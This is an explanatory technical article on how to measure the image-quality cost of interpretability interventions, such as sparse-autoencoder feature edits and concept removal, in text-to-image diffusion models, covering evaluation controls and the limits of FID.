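# Measuring what interpretability interventions cost in image quality in diffusion models

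## Diffusion models and the ways their internal features are altered

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion, SDXL and FLUX are widely used examples. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a network computes along the way. They often test an explanation by finding something inside the network that seems to stand for "red" or "horse", strengthening or removing it, and looking at how the picture changes. This kind of intervention can also spoil the picture. For example, strengthening "red" might turn a woman's dress red but also break the fabric up into blotches or change her face.

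The running example is the prompt "a woman in a green dress standing in a garden", where the task is to make the dress red and leave the rest alone. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the change from a green dress to a red one among the colour edits in its benchmark of 1,000 cases. The garden is a useful setting because much of the scene is green and should stay green.

### From noise to picture

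Training starts from ordinary images. The training procedure mixes each clean image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $n$ in some proportion,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n,$$

and the network learns to predict $n$ from the mixture. (The notation follows Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*.) As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks, until at $t=T$ almost nothing of the image remains.

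Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws pure noise $x_T$, the network predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in it, and the sampler uses that prediction first to guess the clean image and then to build a slightly less noisy one:

$$\tilde{x}_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\tilde{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon.$$

Each such round is one denoising step, and a standard model needs a few dozen. Many models denoise a compressed version of the image, such as a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, and a separate decoder turns the finished grid into pixels, as *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) describes.

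A frozen text encoder (one that is not trained further), such as CLIP or T5, turns the prompt into a list of vectors called the text embedding. The denoising network takes in this embedding through cross-attention, an operation in which each image position draws information from each word.

On its own this often follows the prompt too loosely, so most samplers add classifier-free guidance. They run the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerate the difference. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, write the result as

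$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon_{\text{prompt}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}),$$

where $\omega$ is the guidance scale.

### The network and its activations

The two dominant designs are the U-Net and the diffusion transformer. A U-Net shrinks the image grid to a coarse one, the bottleneck, and expands it again, with skip connections that carry detail from the shrinking half to the growing half. In the U-Net of SDXL Turbo, 11 transformer blocks along this path perform cross-attention (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024, *One-Step is Enough*). A diffusion transformer cuts the image into tokens, one per small patch, and sends them through a stack of similar blocks without a bottleneck. Each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. FLUX.1 is a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. It also learns a slightly different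 target, the velocity at which noise should move toward an image (flow matching).

Both designs have distilled versions, in which developers train a student model to do in a few steps what its teacher does in many. SDXL Turbo needs one to four steps. FLUX.1 has two released versions. Schnell can make an image in a single step, while Dev, which its developers distilled for guidance and not for speed, needs at least 20 (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*). Much interpretability work uses the few-step models because they take less compute to run and have fewer steps to account for.

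An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer, one image position and one denoising step. In one step, a single block of SDXL Turbo produces a 16 by 16 grid of activations, each 1,280 numbers long. A multi-step model runs the same network repeatedly, so a layer produces a trajectory of activations at each position. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this trajectory. The effect of an edit also depends on the step at which it is made. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Tinaz and colleagues could control the layout of a scene only in the early steps. Edits to style worked in the middle steps, and by the end only fine texture could still be changed.

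Researchers can see what an edit did by comparing images generated with and without it from the same random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random draws, above all the starting noise $x_T$. With the deterministic sampler given above, the same seed, prompt and settings give the same image every time. (Some samplers add fresh noise at each step, and those draws have to match as well.) If the garden scene is generated once without changes and once with the activations pushed toward red, every difference between the two images comes from the push. With a new seed, the woman and the garden would also change, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the edit from chance. The image without the push is the edited image's unedited counterpart. A difference between the two isn't necessarily damage, because a small push at an early step affects all the later ones and can rearrange a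 scene without making the image worse.

### Sparse autoencoders

The single numbers in an activation seldom mean anything by themselves. The usual explanation is that networks represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, by letting the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

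$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ enforces sparsity, often by keeping the $k$ largest positive values and setting the others to zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ toward $h$. Xu and colleagues' SAEs have 18,432 features for activations of 1,152 numbers, and in one family of these SAEs at most 64 features are active at a time.

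As a toy example, suppose an activation on the dress is $h=(2,\,0,\,0.5)$, and the SAE has two features, "green" with direction $(1,0,0)$ and "red" with direction $(0,1,0)$. Let the encoder measure how far $h$ extends along each direction, with all offsets zero. Then $z=(2,\,0)$, so green is active at strength 2 and red is off. No feature represents the third number, which might encode the sheen of the fabric, so the decoder returns $\hat{h}=(2,\,0,\,0)$. The reconstruction error is $h-\hat{h}=(0,\,0,\,0.5)$.

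Real SAEs have more features than the activations have dimensions, but their reconstructions still contain some error because only a few features may be active at once. The size of this error varies widely. Across the 150 SAEs that Xu and colleagues trained on two diffusion transformers, reconstructions captured between 75 and 99.97 percent of the variance in the activations. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) used one SAE for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL and captured about 60 percent.

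Features have no names at first, so researchers name them by looking at the image patches where each is most active, or search for them by text. Xu and colleagues compare the words "red dress" with those patches in a shared image-text space. That search can just as easily return a feature for dresses as one for redness, so they also try subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching.

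### Two ways to write an edit back

To turn the dress red, change the feature list from $z=(2,0)$ to $z'=(0,2)$. There are two ways to get this change into the diffusion model. An additive edit keeps the original activation and adds only the difference:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z) = (2,0,0.5)+(-2,2,0) = (0,\,2,\,0.5).$$

A replacement edit throws the original activation away and puts in the decoder's output:

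$$h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{dec}} = (0,\,2,\,0).$$

The results differ by exactly the reconstruction error, which is the sheen in this example. This holds for any SAE and any edit. When nothing is edited ($z'=z$), the additive route returns the activation unchanged, but replacement returns $\hat{h}$, which can already make the picture worse. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) found that reconstructions explaining 88 percent of the variance still lost some aesthetic quality, and fixed this by adding the error back.

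Both routes are in use. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, set them side by side and place SAeUron and SAEmnesia, two SAE methods for removing concepts, on the replacement side. Surkov and colleagues add. Their edit does not even consult the current feature list; it adds a chosen multiple of one direction at chosen positions. Xu and colleagues do likewise, with

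$$h' = h + M\,\rho\,R\,u,$$

where $u$ is the feature's direction at length one, $M$ is 1 on the dress and 0 elsewhere, $R$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and step, and $\rho$ is the strength. A strength of 0.15 thus means a push of 15 percent of the usual length. In the toy example, adding red alone gives $(2,2,0.5)$, with the green still there, and the later layers have to make something of the mixture.

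Guidance combines a pass with the prompt and a pass without it, and an edit can be applied to both. Surkov and colleagues found that adding a feature in both passes makes the effects inhibit each other, so they add it in the pass with the prompt and subtract it in the pass without. If the edit shifts both predictions by $\delta$, the difference that guidance amplifies does not change, and the guided prediction shifts only by $\delta$. With opposite signs, it shifts by roughly $(1+2\omega)\,\delta$. It is therefore hard to judge from an edit's strength how much it changed the guided prediction without also knowing the guidance setting.

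Additive edits keep the reconstruction error, but a large enough edit along any direction still produces an out-of-distribution activation, one that the model never produces when it runs undisturbed. Cassano and colleagues blame such activations for the visible artifacts they saw when removing objects.

### From bottleneck offsets to sparse features

Editing activations is older than SAEs. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, showed that adding an offset to the U-Net's bottleneck activations, which they called h-space, changes the meaning of the image that a frozen, pretrained model generates. Haas and colleagues summarize the appeal of h-space: the same offset has the same effect on different images, a larger offset has a stronger effect, and offsets for different attributes can be added together. But when they swapped the bottleneck activations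 of two generated portraits and held the noise fixed, traits such as gender swapped while the background stayed, so the bottleneck does not determine the whole picture. They also found that small random offsets did almost nothing and large ones quickly degraded the image. Kwon and colleagues had already proposed a measure of quality deficiency at each step.

In 2024, researchers began applying SAEs, already used on language models, to image generation. Daujotas trained one on 1.4 million CLIP image embeddings, each a single vector summarising a picture, edited the features, and had the diffusion model Kandinsky 2.2 draw the result. These edits were made outside the diffusion model. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs inside one, on four blocks of SDXL Turbo. Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues, in *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one in the latent space of a diffusion model and got meaningful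 changes from editing a single feature at a single step. Shabalin and colleagues then applied the approach to FLUX.1. Later work has mostly addressed how to handle the different steps of generation. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of three moments in the process, while Yeung and colleagues trained one SAE on whole trajectories.

### Three kinds of intervention

**Inserting an interpretable layer.** A concept bottleneck forces generation through a short list of named concepts. In classifiers, where the idea originated, the prediction depends only on this list. A picture contains far more than any list can name, so the generative version by Ismail and colleagues (2024) adds an unnamed channel for everything else, with a training penalty that discourages it from duplicating the named concepts, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains. In a diffusion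 model, the bottleneck sits in the middle of the denoising network. At each step it either infers the concepts from the noisy image or takes values from the user, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). In the garden scene, the user would overwrite "dress colour: green" with "red". Adding the bottleneck changes the architecture, and developers usually train the weights around it. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a variant by Kulkarni and colleagues that needs less computation because it reads the concepts from the internal representation of an already trained generator. An SAE that replaces activations with its reconstructions also counts as an inserted layer, but its features are learned rather than named. Any loss of image quality from an inserted layer affects every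 image, edited or not.

**Changing a feature's strength.** The red push described above is this kind of change. It usually acts on activations during image generation, without changing the weights, but it can also act earlier, on the text embedding. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) trains an SAE on the text encoder, encodes a phrase naming the concept, and adds the decoded result to the prompt's embedding with a multiplier $\lambda$, which is positive to add the concept and negative to remove it. The same SAE works for every image model that shares the text encoder. But a text embedding has no image positions, so a mask can't confine the red to the dress.

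**Concept removal** aims to stop a model from drawing something, such as nudity, a living artist's style or, in the benchmarks, horses, whatever the prompt. Many methods change the weights. ESD fine-tunes the model away from the concept, while UCE computes a direct correction to the weights through which the network reads the prompt. Other methods edit the text embedding or, like SAeUron, suppress features in the activations. Lei and Yao point out that changing the weights requires no extra control during generation but generally requires another update for each new target, whereas edits made during generation can switch targets freely. Most removal methods were developed on Stable Diffusion 1.x and its U-Net, as *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) observes, so the evidence leans toward older models.

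For a removal, the unedited counterpart is the image the original model generates from the same seed. One picture is not enough to judge the removal, because removing "green" to get rid of a green dress can also change the lawn in that picture and the grass in images from other prompts.

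## What counts as a loss of quality

Blotchy fabric or a smeared face plainly makes the garden picture worse. It is harder to judge whether quality has dropped if the result is a flawless photograph of a different woman, or if the woman and the garden are preserved but the dress stays mostly green. "Quality" covers several properties that can move in opposite directions, so researchers have to choose which to measure before they can call a change a loss.

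### Five quantities

Each row of the table describes a result for the garden scene that does well on one quantity and badly on another.

| Quantity | What it measures | Does well on it | Does badly on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target effect | How much of the intended change the intervention produced | The dress is a vivid red | Fidelity: the fabric breaks up into blotches |
| Fidelity | How far images look like plausible, artifact-free members of the reference set, whatever they depict | A crisp photograph of a woman in a red dress | Preservation: she is a different woman, on a beach |
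| Diversity | How much images made from the same prompt differ from one another | Twenty seeds give twenty women, poses and places | Prompt alignment: half of the places aren't gardens |
| Prompt alignment | How well the image matches the text it was generated from | Every seed gives a woman in a green dress in a garden | Diversity: she always stands in the same pose |
| Preservation | How little the intervention changed what it was not meant to change | The woman and the garden are identical to the original | Target effect: only the hem turned pink |

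The literature has no common vocabulary for these. *Sparse Relaxed-Lasso Steering*, which selects SAE features for edits to the text encoder, describes alignment, consistency and quality as competing aims. Its "alignment" means that the image shows the requested attribute, which is "target effect" in the table.

The difference matters because a successful edit often lowers prompt alignment. The garden prompt asks for a green dress, so the more successfully the edit turns it red, the worse the image fits the prompt. A CLIP score rates how well an image fits a text, so it can measure either prompt alignment or target effect, depending on the text. Surkov and colleagues measure target effect by comparing the edited image with a prompt that describes the edited scene. In *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa (2026) train a small module that strengthens an artistic style in a frozen model. They compare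 the result with the original prompt and find that this score stays stable as the style grows stronger. For the red dress, a sensible compromise is to score the image against only the part of the prompt that the edit should leave unchanged, "a woman standing in a garden".

Fidelity is just as poor a guide to whether an edit worked. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) steered a model toward chosen classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. Their method produced the right class in 96.6 percent of images, compared with 86.0 percent for an older method that used a classifier trained on noisy images. The two methods had almost the same fidelity, with FIDs of 41.4 and 41.9.

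Diversity is the easiest of the five to overlook, because it can collapse while every image looks fine. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) took prompts whose images split about evenly between two outcomes, such as a subject facing left or right, and raised the guidance scale. One outcome took a growing share of the images, although some variety remained even at high guidance. An edit that pushes every image along the same direction could plausibly reduce diversity too. Detecting such a loss requires several images per prompt. *STRIDE* (2026), a method for restoring diversity in one-step models, uses ten for each of 2,000 prompts. The paper also notes that some attention-based guidance methods designed to raise fidelity reduce diversity.

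### The cost and its two parts

Let $x_0$ be the unedited counterpart for some prompt and seed, $x_e$ the edited image, and $Q$ a quality score for which higher is better. The cost of the intervention is the expected drop in that score,

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(x_0) - Q(x_e)\,\big],$$

where the average runs over prompts and seeds. Comparing edited images with unrelated unedited ones would give the same expected value, but a noisier estimate. The variance of a paired difference is

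$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(x_0)\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(Q(x_e)\big) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q(x_0),Q(x_e)\big),$$

and the last term is large when a seed that gives a good picture without the edit also tends to give a good one with it. An early edit that rearranges the whole scene weakens this link, so the experiment needs more images.

Some interventions put a new layer into the network and then edit something inside that layer. Let $x_L$ be the image made with the layer in place and nothing edited. The cost then splits exactly:

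$$C = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x_0)-Q(x_L)\big]}_{\text{inserting the layer}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x_L)-Q(x_e)\big]}_{\text{making the edit}}.$$

Suppose the garden images average 8.0 out of 10 for fidelity (the numbers here are invented). Replacing the activations with an SAE's reconstruction lowers the average to 7.6, and adding the red edit lowers it to 6.9. The whole intervention lowers fidelity by 1.1 points, 0.4 from the reconstruction and 0.7 from the edit. Someone who compared the edited images only with images made using the reconstruction alone would miss more than a third of the loss.

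Additive edits have no insertion cost. Wu and Summa confirmed this for their module: at zero strength, the network's output matched the original model's up to rounding error. Xu and colleagues get the same result when they suppress a style, because they add the SAE's reconstruction error back. (With one of their five ways of preparing the SAE's input this holds for the SAE's input but not exactly for the model's own activation.)

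The definition of quality loss needs some care when a score isn't computed from a single image. FID compares sets of images, so the loss is the FID of the edited set minus the FID of the unedited set, both measured against the same reference images. Preservation measures an image's distance from its counterpart, so the counterpart itself scores zero, the best possible score. The two parts of the preservation loss still add up to the total, but the second part is no longer the distance between $x_L$ and $x_e$, because an edit can partly undo what the layer changed.

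An average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across images. If the mean score drops by half a point, every image may have lost half a point, or one in ten may have lost five points and the rest nothing. The difference matters to someone who needs every image to be usable, so it helps to report the share of badly damaged images alongside the mean.

### Comparing methods at equal effect

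An intervention that does nothing causes no loss of quality. Weak settings distort many comparisons for a similar reason, because they look gentle when they may simply have little effect. For example, *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) found that the weakest of its fixed steering strengths gave the lowest preservation error. A small loss of quality is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much effect the intervention had.

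Suppose methods A and B can both turn dresses red. The numbers below are invented. The first column shows the share of dresses that turned red, and the other columns show the fidelity lost on a 10-point scale.

| Dresses turned red | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 2.0 |

B loses less quality than A in every row. But A's developers recommend the weak setting in the first row, and B's recommend the strong one in the last. At those settings the quality loss is 0.5 for A and 2.0 for B, so A looks four times gentler, entirely because it turns half as many dresses red.

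If no tested strength gives exactly 60 percent, one can interpolate between the settings on either side. If a method never reaches 60 percent, its quality loss at that level is undefined and is best reported as "not reached". The curves may also cross, in which case the better method depends on how much effect the user wants. Plotting the whole curve shows this. *Semantic Editing with Coupled Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) runs each editing method at several settings and plots fit to the edit prompt against distance from the source image.

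Holding the damage constant and comparing the effects is equally valid. Surkov and colleagues compare how close each method gets to the edit prompt at a given LPIPS distance from the original image. Wu and Summa match methods on preservation, measured as the CLIP similarity between the edited image and its counterpart. They compare their method with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model through small additions to its weights. Their method shifted the style by 0.0240 at a preservation of 0.931, while LoRA shifted it by 0.0170 at 0.930, an advantage of 41 percent. Their largest reported advantage, 80 percent, comes from a looser match, with preservation at 0.867 for their method and 0.877 for LoRA. Because their method also changed the image more in that comparison, part of the extra style shift may be due to the extra damage.

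Two methods can match on one measure of quality and differ on another. Wu and Summa compared their method with one that blends in activations from a style reference image. At about the same CLIP similarity to the original, the two methods produced similar style shifts (0.025 for theirs and 0.022 for blending), but the LPIPS distance from the original was 2.9 times as large with blending.

Xu and colleagues compare methods without matching the size of their effects. For each image they try ten strengths, keep the one with the highest target score, and report the LPIPS distance outside the edited region at that strength. Some of their comparisons still hold. On SANA-Sprint, a fast diffusion transformer, they tested whether subtracting "dress" from "red dress" finds a better feature. With one of their SAEs, subtraction raised the target gain from 0.026 to 0.032 and lowered the outside change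 from 0.167 to 0.157, which is better under any reasonable matching. On the slower SANA model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled, subtraction with the same SAE raised both the target gain (from 0.022 to 0.029) and the outside change (from 0.226 to 0.234), so these averages aren't enough to tell which search is better at equal effect.

Selecting the strongest effect can also change the image more than necessary. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't increase the target score but nearly doubled the change outside the region. Where several strengths give the same effect, the fair comparison uses the one that causes the least change outside the region.

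### Controls

A measured cost of 0.7 is hard to interpret alone. Five control conditions help, and each rules out a different explanation.

Even without an intervention, some images have artifacts, and judges make mistakes. Cassano and colleagues asked a vision-language model to flag corrupted images, and it flagged 2 percent of those from an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. On a smaller set of 150 images, it flagged 10 percent of the unmodified model's images, while the majority of human annotators flagged none. An artifact rate of 12 percent after an edit would be far above the first baseline but close to the second.

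**Reconstruction only** means running the model with the layer inserted and nothing edited. This produces $x_L$, which is needed to separate the two parts of the quality loss.

**A random direction of equal length** shows whether the damage comes from the chosen feature or from pushing activations that far in any direction. If a random push of 15 percent of the usual activation length blotches the dress as badly as the red push does, redness isn't the cause. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) applies the same control to the starting noise, rotating it by equal angles along a direction derived from the prompt and along a random one. The meaning of the image changes faster along the prompt-derived direction. For language models, *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) also includes randomly sampled steering vectors, at two strengths, among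 its baselines.

A random direction may be too weak a comparison, though, because it probably matches nothing the network uses. In their style experiments, Xu and colleagues compare against a real feature chosen for a different style. Suppressing the feature chosen for a style removed that style in 53.8 percent of SANA-Sprint images, compared with 3.5 percent when they suppressed a feature chosen for another style. This shows that the effect is specific to the feature, but it is weaker evidence about damage. Their rule changes a feature only where it is unusually active, and a feature for the wrong style may seldom be active enough to be changed.

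**A rewritten prompt** is what an ordinary user would try, asking for "a woman in a red dress standing in a garden" with the same seed. It also controls for content. If the quality score is higher for green dresses, the rewritten prompt will show the same drop, which means the edit didn't cause it. However, it is a weak standard for judging how well an edit preserves the rest of the image. Across Xu and colleagues' benchmark, rewriting the prompt on SANA-Sprint gave a target gain of 0.038 and an LPIPS distance of 0.39 outside the edited region. A direction computed from the difference between the two prompts' activations, and applied only inside the region, gave a similar gain of 0.039 with a distance of 0.15.

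The distance between two unedited images of the garden scene, generated from the same prompt with different seeds, gives a scale for natural variation against which to judge an edit. If such pairs typically differ by 0.6 in LPIPS (an invented figure), an edit that moves the image by 0.1 kept most of the picture, while one that moves it by 0.55 kept little beyond what any two images from that prompt share. The same check helps with set-level scores, because two batches of unedited images also differ somewhat by chance.

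### Hard cases

**A horse becomes a convincing cow.** Suppose someone removes the concept "horse" from a model, then prompts it for a horse in a field and gets a perfect photograph of a cow. Fidelity is intact, but prompt alignment has to fall because the prompt still specifies a horse. The target effect is complete if the aim was "no horses", but not if the aim was an empty field. UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing objects and styles, uses the first standard and counts a removal as successful when a classifier no longer recognises the target. A field with a grey smear in place of the horse would also pass this test, so the success rate needs a fidelity score beside it.

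**A deleted object can reappear elsewhere in the image.** Surkov and colleagues describe this as a common failure when they try to delete objects. A score computed only where the object used to be would miss it. The target effect of a deletion therefore has to be measured over the whole image, whereas that of a recolouring can be measured on the dress alone. The reappearing object also lowers preservation, because it replaces background that should have stayed the same.

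**A style change alters every pixel.** If the garden scene becomes a woodblock print, LPIPS will be large even when the edit is flawless. Preservation has to mean that the woman, the dress and the layout are still there. CLIP similarity between the two images only partly solves this. In Wu and Summa's experiments, it fell at every step as the style grew stronger, so some of the measured loss was probably the intended change. Comparing methods at an equal style shift reduces the problem. One can also check whether a classifier still recognises the object, as Xu and colleagues do for style removal. That test ignores style, but a different woman in a different pose would also pass.

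**The image is blank but clean.** A smooth grey rectangle contains no horse and no blotches, so a judge who looks only for visible defects might pass it. It still fails on fidelity, because it wouldn't plausibly belong to a set of photographs, and on preservation, because the field is gone. To keep such images from passing, Cassano and colleagues tell their vision-language judge to mark an image as bad if it is mostly one uniform colour with little meaningful content.

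**The edit improves the picture.** The loss of quality is then negative, which the definition allows. In *DuET*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) studied models that edit an existing image according to an instruction. For ten of the 50 denoising steps, they hid the source image from the model and gave it only a caption of the desired result. On the editing model FLUX2-Klein 4B, the score for perceptual quality, which is the lower of a naturalness rating and an artifact rating, rose from 7.46 to 8.01. But SSIM, a measure of how well the structure of the source image survives, fell from 0.815 to 0.749. When they kept the source image and only improved the wording of the instruction during those steps, perceptual quality was almost unchanged at 7.47 and SSIM fell only to 0.805. Adding the two changes into a single total would hide this trade-off, which someone retouching a portrait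 would probably refuse but someone illustrating a story might accept.

Lower image quality should not count against an intervention when it is the intended effect. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) steers an image model to produce blurry pictures, but only for prompts about bananas. Blur therefore counts as a loss of quality only on other prompts, where the steered image should stay close to the unsteered one. Ordinary steering blurred those images too, while a version that adjusts its strength to the input left them mostly sharp.

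## Distances between sets of images: FID and its successors

Most papers on altering diffusion models report image fidelity using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. FID measures the distance between a set of generated images and a reference set, usually of real photographs, so a lower value means the sets are closer. For text-to-image models, the reference set is usually COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. For models that generate images of a requested class, it is ImageNet, which sorts its photographs into 1,000 classes.

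### Computing FID

The first step is to run every image in both sets through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and keep the 2,048 numbers that it computes just before its final decision. These are the image's features. Averaging them over each set gives two mean vectors, $\mu_r$ for the reference images and $\mu_g$ for the generated ones. Each set also has a covariance matrix, $\Sigma_r$ or $\Sigma_g$, which records how much each feature varies from image to image and which features vary together. The Fréchet formula combines the four:

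$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If there were only one feature, the formula would shrink to a version that Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces back to Maurice Fréchet's work of 1957:

$$(m_r-m_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2,$$

with $m$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation.

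Suppose the one feature measures sharpness (the numbers are invented). Four real garden photographs have the values 4, 4, 6 and 6, and four edited images have 5, 5, 9 and 9. The means are 5 and 7, and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, so the distance is $(7-5)^2+(2-1)^2=5$.

We can also get the same 5 by pairing the images in order, so that each 4 moves to a 5 and each 6 moves to a 9. The squared moves are 1, 1, 9 and 9, which average 5. The Fréchet distance is the lowest average squared move that turns one set into the other, provided both sets have the bell shape of a Gaussian distribution, or at least the same shape up to shifting and stretching. With 2,048 features the idea is the same, and the matrix square root accounts for features that vary together.

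The formula uses only the means and covariances, even when the shapes of the distributions differ. Take a third set of eight images, six with the value 5, one with 3 and one with 7. Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 1, like the real photographs, so the distance is zero even though the two sets have no value in common. Jayasumana and colleagues showed in 2024 that the Inception features of standard datasets fail tests for a Gaussian shape, as Lee and Kim recount in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026). When features are not Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound on the true cost of moving one set onto the other, a result that Wu credits to a 1990 paper by Gelbrich.

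### Rare damage

This matters for interventions because an edit may ruin a few images and leave the rest alone. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on undamaged images, and the edit shifts 5 percent of them by 3 standard deviations. The mean rises to $0.05\times3=0.15$. The variance rises to $1+0.05\times0.95\times3^2=1.4275$, which makes the standard deviation 1.195. The distance from the undamaged set is

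$$0.15^2+0.195^2\approx0.06.$$

If the edit shifts every image by 3, the distance is 9. Shifting only one image in twenty by the same amount produces less than 1 percent of that distance, not 5 percent.

The reason is that both terms in the formula are squares of quantities that grow roughly in proportion to the share of damaged images. Halving that share to 2.5 percent cuts the distance to 0.016, nearly a quarter of its previous value. More severe damage produces a somewhat larger fraction of the full distance, meaning the distance when every image is damaged. With a shift of 10 standard deviations, damaging 5 percent of the images produces 2.2 percent of the full distance. This fraction can't exceed 5 percent, because the Fréchet formula never exceeds the average squared distance the images must move to turn one set into the other, and moving one image in twenty gives only a twentieth of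 the average for moving them all.

Shifting every image by a quarter of a standard deviation also produces a distance of 0.06. Like an average score, then, FID may not distinguish one smeared face in twenty from a very slight softening of every picture, though the artifact rate does.

Real FIDs use 2,048 features, so these figures illustrate the pattern and don't predict the result for any model. There is a second reason to expect FID to respond weakly to local damage. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, point out that training for recognition teaches a network to ignore texture and sharpness, because they don't change what an object is. The network then averages its features over the whole image, which dilutes local flaws. Blotches on a dress, for example, may barely change the features.

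Their alternative replaces recognition features with codes from an encoder that learned to reconstruct images. The encoder converts each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096, and the metric compares how often each code, and each pair of neighbouring codes, occurs in the two sets. When Jia and colleagues distorted 1,000 images in ten steps, this distance rose steadily with every type of distortion they tried. It still compares totals over whole sets, so a few ruined images can also go undetected.

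### The number of images

FID also depends heavily on the number of images used to compute it. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) removes concepts from FLUX.1 Dev by correcting the direction in which the model moves noise toward an image. The paper reports FID against COCO at two sample sizes, for its own method and several others.

| | 480 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
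| Unmodified FLUX.1 Dev | 115.27 | 21.32 |
| Their removal method | 106.94 to 114.10 | 21.70 |
| Results after removal that beat the unmodified model | 10 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

The unmodified model's FID is more than five times as high with 480 images as with 10,000. Removing a concept looks as likely to improve fidelity as to harm it when measured on 480 images, but every removal method does some harm when measured on 10,000. The comparison isn't controlled, because the small samples come from removing objects and artists' styles and the large ones from removing nudity. Most of the 10,000-image scores, including the unmodified model's, also come from an earlier paper. Still, it's hard to believe that half of the removals tested with 480 images made FLUX better at drawing everyday scenes. The lowest FID in those tests, 106.94, came from removing three objects at once, which also lowered the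 CLIP score for prompt alignment from 30.85 to 29.33.

Much of the inflation arises because a set of 480 images can vary in at most 479 independent directions, so its measured spread is zero in the other 1,569 of the 2,048. The reference set does vary in those directions, and the formula counts the missing spread as a difference between the sets. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, note that a reliable estimate of the covariance needs far more than 2,048 images, and they use 50,000.

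Even with enough images the score stays somewhat too high. Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *HistoFID*, write the expected score from $N$ images as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{FID}_N] \approx \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{c}{N},$$

where $\text{FID}_\infty$ is the value that an unlimited number of images would give. If $c$ were the same for every model, comparing models at equal $N$ would solve the problem. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that it isn't.

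For example, suppose the original model scores 30 on 5,000 images and 26 on 10,000, while the edited model scores 29.5 and 26.5. The edited model looks better on the smaller sample but worse on the larger one. Solving the equation for each model gives $c=40{,}000$ and $\text{FID}_\infty=22$ for the original, and $c=30{,}000$ and $\text{FID}_\infty=23.5$ for the edited one. The edit therefore reduced quality, which could not be seen from the scores on 5,000 images alone. Chong and Forsyth proposed this kind of extrapolation as a remedy, although it needs accurate scores at the finite sample sizes.

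An edit could plausibly lower $c$ by making the images less varied, because the average of a less varied set has less sampling error. If so, a small sample would inflate the edited model's FID less than the original model's.

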